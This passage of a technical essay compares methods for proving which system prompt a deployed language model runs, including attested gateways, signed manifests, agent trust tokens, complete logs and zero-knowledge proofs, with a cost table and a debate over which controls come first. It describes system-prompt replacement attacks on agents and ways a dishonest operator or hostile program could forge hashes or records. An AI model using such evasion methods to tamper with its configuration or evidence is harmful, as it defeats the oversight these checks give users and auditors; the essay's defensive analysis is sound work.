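No published system seems to cover all six links for a system prompt. Tinfoil's live service may come closest to covering the links from the repository to the user's connection. A new release automatically produces measurements and an entry in a public log, and the customer's software checks them before it sends anything. But the company's documentation lists the configuration file's contents as the model, program packages, machine image and computing resources, and doesn't mention a system prompt. Each response names the server that produced it, but that isn't a signed receipt for the prompt and answer.

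Bicakci's untested design for grant applications covers the later links, from the signed manifest to the signed record of each answer, but has no link back to a reviewed commit. Combining the two approaches looks feasible because Tinfoil's configuration file could include the hash of a prompt template.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* presents AEGIS, a gateway that passes requests on unchanged. Its trusted part has only 851 lines of code. The client, or a programming agent working for it, reads the source, rebuilds the program, checks the public log and then accepts only a gateway whose measurement matches that build. In a small trial, one programming agent found eight of the ten flaws that the researchers had planted, and another found all ten. AEGIS would stop a gateway's owner from secretly adding a sentence to a request, but it assumes that the model's supplier is honest.

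*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) covers agents that work for different organisations. Suppose the airline's assistant contacts a hotel's booking agent. The airline issues its assistant a signed token containing hashes of the approved system prompt, model and tools, and the hotel compares these with what the assistant is running. In the researchers' tests with a replaced system prompt, models refused to comply in 27% of attempts without this check, while the system stopped every attempt with it.

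These results come from a simulation in which one program computed and compared the hashes. A dishonest airline could report the approved hash while running another prompt, unless hardware signed the report. The simulation checked only the agent that made the request, not the agents that handled it later. Nguyen and Husain also exclude instructions hidden in data.

Camargo suggests, but hasn't built, a manifest with separate hashes for the weights, the system prompt, the retrieved material, changes to the model's internal signals, score adjustments and the sampling settings. An auditor could then tell whether the airline had changed its prompt or its score adjustments, which she can't do from the answers.

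### What the methods cost and who benefits

The effort ratings below are rough judgements. The delays for web proofs and cryptographic proofs are Grigor and colleagues' estimates.

| Method | Engineering effort | Delay | Special hardware | What the operator discloses | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review and signed releases | Low | Minutes or hours before a release | None | Nothing outside the company | The operator's staff |
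| Complete logs | Moderate | Milliseconds per answer if each record must reach the disk | None | Passengers' data, to whoever reads the log | Staff, and later auditors and courts |
| Published prompts | Low | None | None | The full wording | The public |
| Attested gateway with receipts | High | Milliseconds per request | TEE | The gateway's code, and the template if users are to check it | Customers and passengers |
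| Web proofs | Moderate | 2 to 5 times the normal response time | None | Selected parts of each request | Customers and auditors |
| Reruns | Moderate | Slight for the provider | GPU for most verifiers | Weights and full prompts, to the verifier | Customers who rent open models |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Very high | 100 to 10,000 times the original computation | Many GPUs | Commitments only | Passengers, if the prompt is secret |

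The simplest form of signing protects only against accidental changes. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes software that hashes each prompt file on installation and keeps a signed list. By default, the signing key is on the same computer, so a hostile program running under the user's account could forge the list. A company-wide signing key would fix this, but the software doesn't support one yet.

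Attested gateways add little delay. AEGIS adds about six milliseconds to each request. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) tested another gateway with 30 live requests. Checking the hardware report and setting up the encrypted session each took under 5 milliseconds in 95% of cases, and the client does both only once per session. The answers took about 3.3 seconds. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open system that runs the whole model in TEEs, reduces the delay from attestation to a few milliseconds per request by reusing results for a time. The engineering is a larger burden than the delay, since somebody has to keep the trusted code small, make its builds reproducible and publish a reference value for every release.

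### Which controls should come first

One view is that operators should begin with review, signed releases and complete logs. The prompt failures that xAI and Anthropic have publicly explained were mostly mistakes or breaches of internal process, and ordinary controls could have stopped or shortened several of them. These controls are also cheap, and the more advanced methods depend on them. If nobody reviewed a manifest, a TEE that measures it may give the passenger precise evidence of a configuration that was itself a mistake. Of the methods in the table of six changes, only the complete log would give the airline's engineers the actual words behind the database override and the hidden notice.

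Even designs with mathematical proofs depend on complete logs. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proves that an agent's certified actions comply with its rules unless someone forges a signature or finds two texts with the same hash, or the deployment fails in one of several listed ways. Those failures include a tampered recorder and a record that leaves out events, so the proof is of little use to an operator whose logs are incomplete.

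The opposing view is that none of this protects users from the operator. Sokolov points out that the software under suspicion supplies every field of a signed action record. *Safety cases we can check together* similarly argues that outsiders can't confirm that the model they use is the one the AI developer assessed in its safety report. *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, an essay about the authorities that issue website certificates, contrasts a written policy, where an auditor checks compliance by sampling, with a policy that measured software applies and reports. Its example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, where the user's device decides whether to trust a server.

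With AEGIS, the client sends nothing until the gateway passes the check. A receipt arrives after the passenger has disclosed her booking and perhaps her illness, and she may never check it.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different threats in mind. Internal controls are the better first measure against a careless employee. An airline that profits from vouchers, however, can rewrite the records these controls produce, and better controls also help its management apply a harmful instruction consistently. Outside verification doesn't stop that instruction either, but it can force the airline to issue it openly or keep it behind a commitment that an auditor can ask to have opened.

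The airline can add a TEE next year and lose only the protection it would have had until then, but it can't go back and commit to this year's logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 records, so publishing roots for a day's 72,000 answers would cost about $1.66. It therefore makes sense to build the internal controls first but publish the log's roots from the first day.
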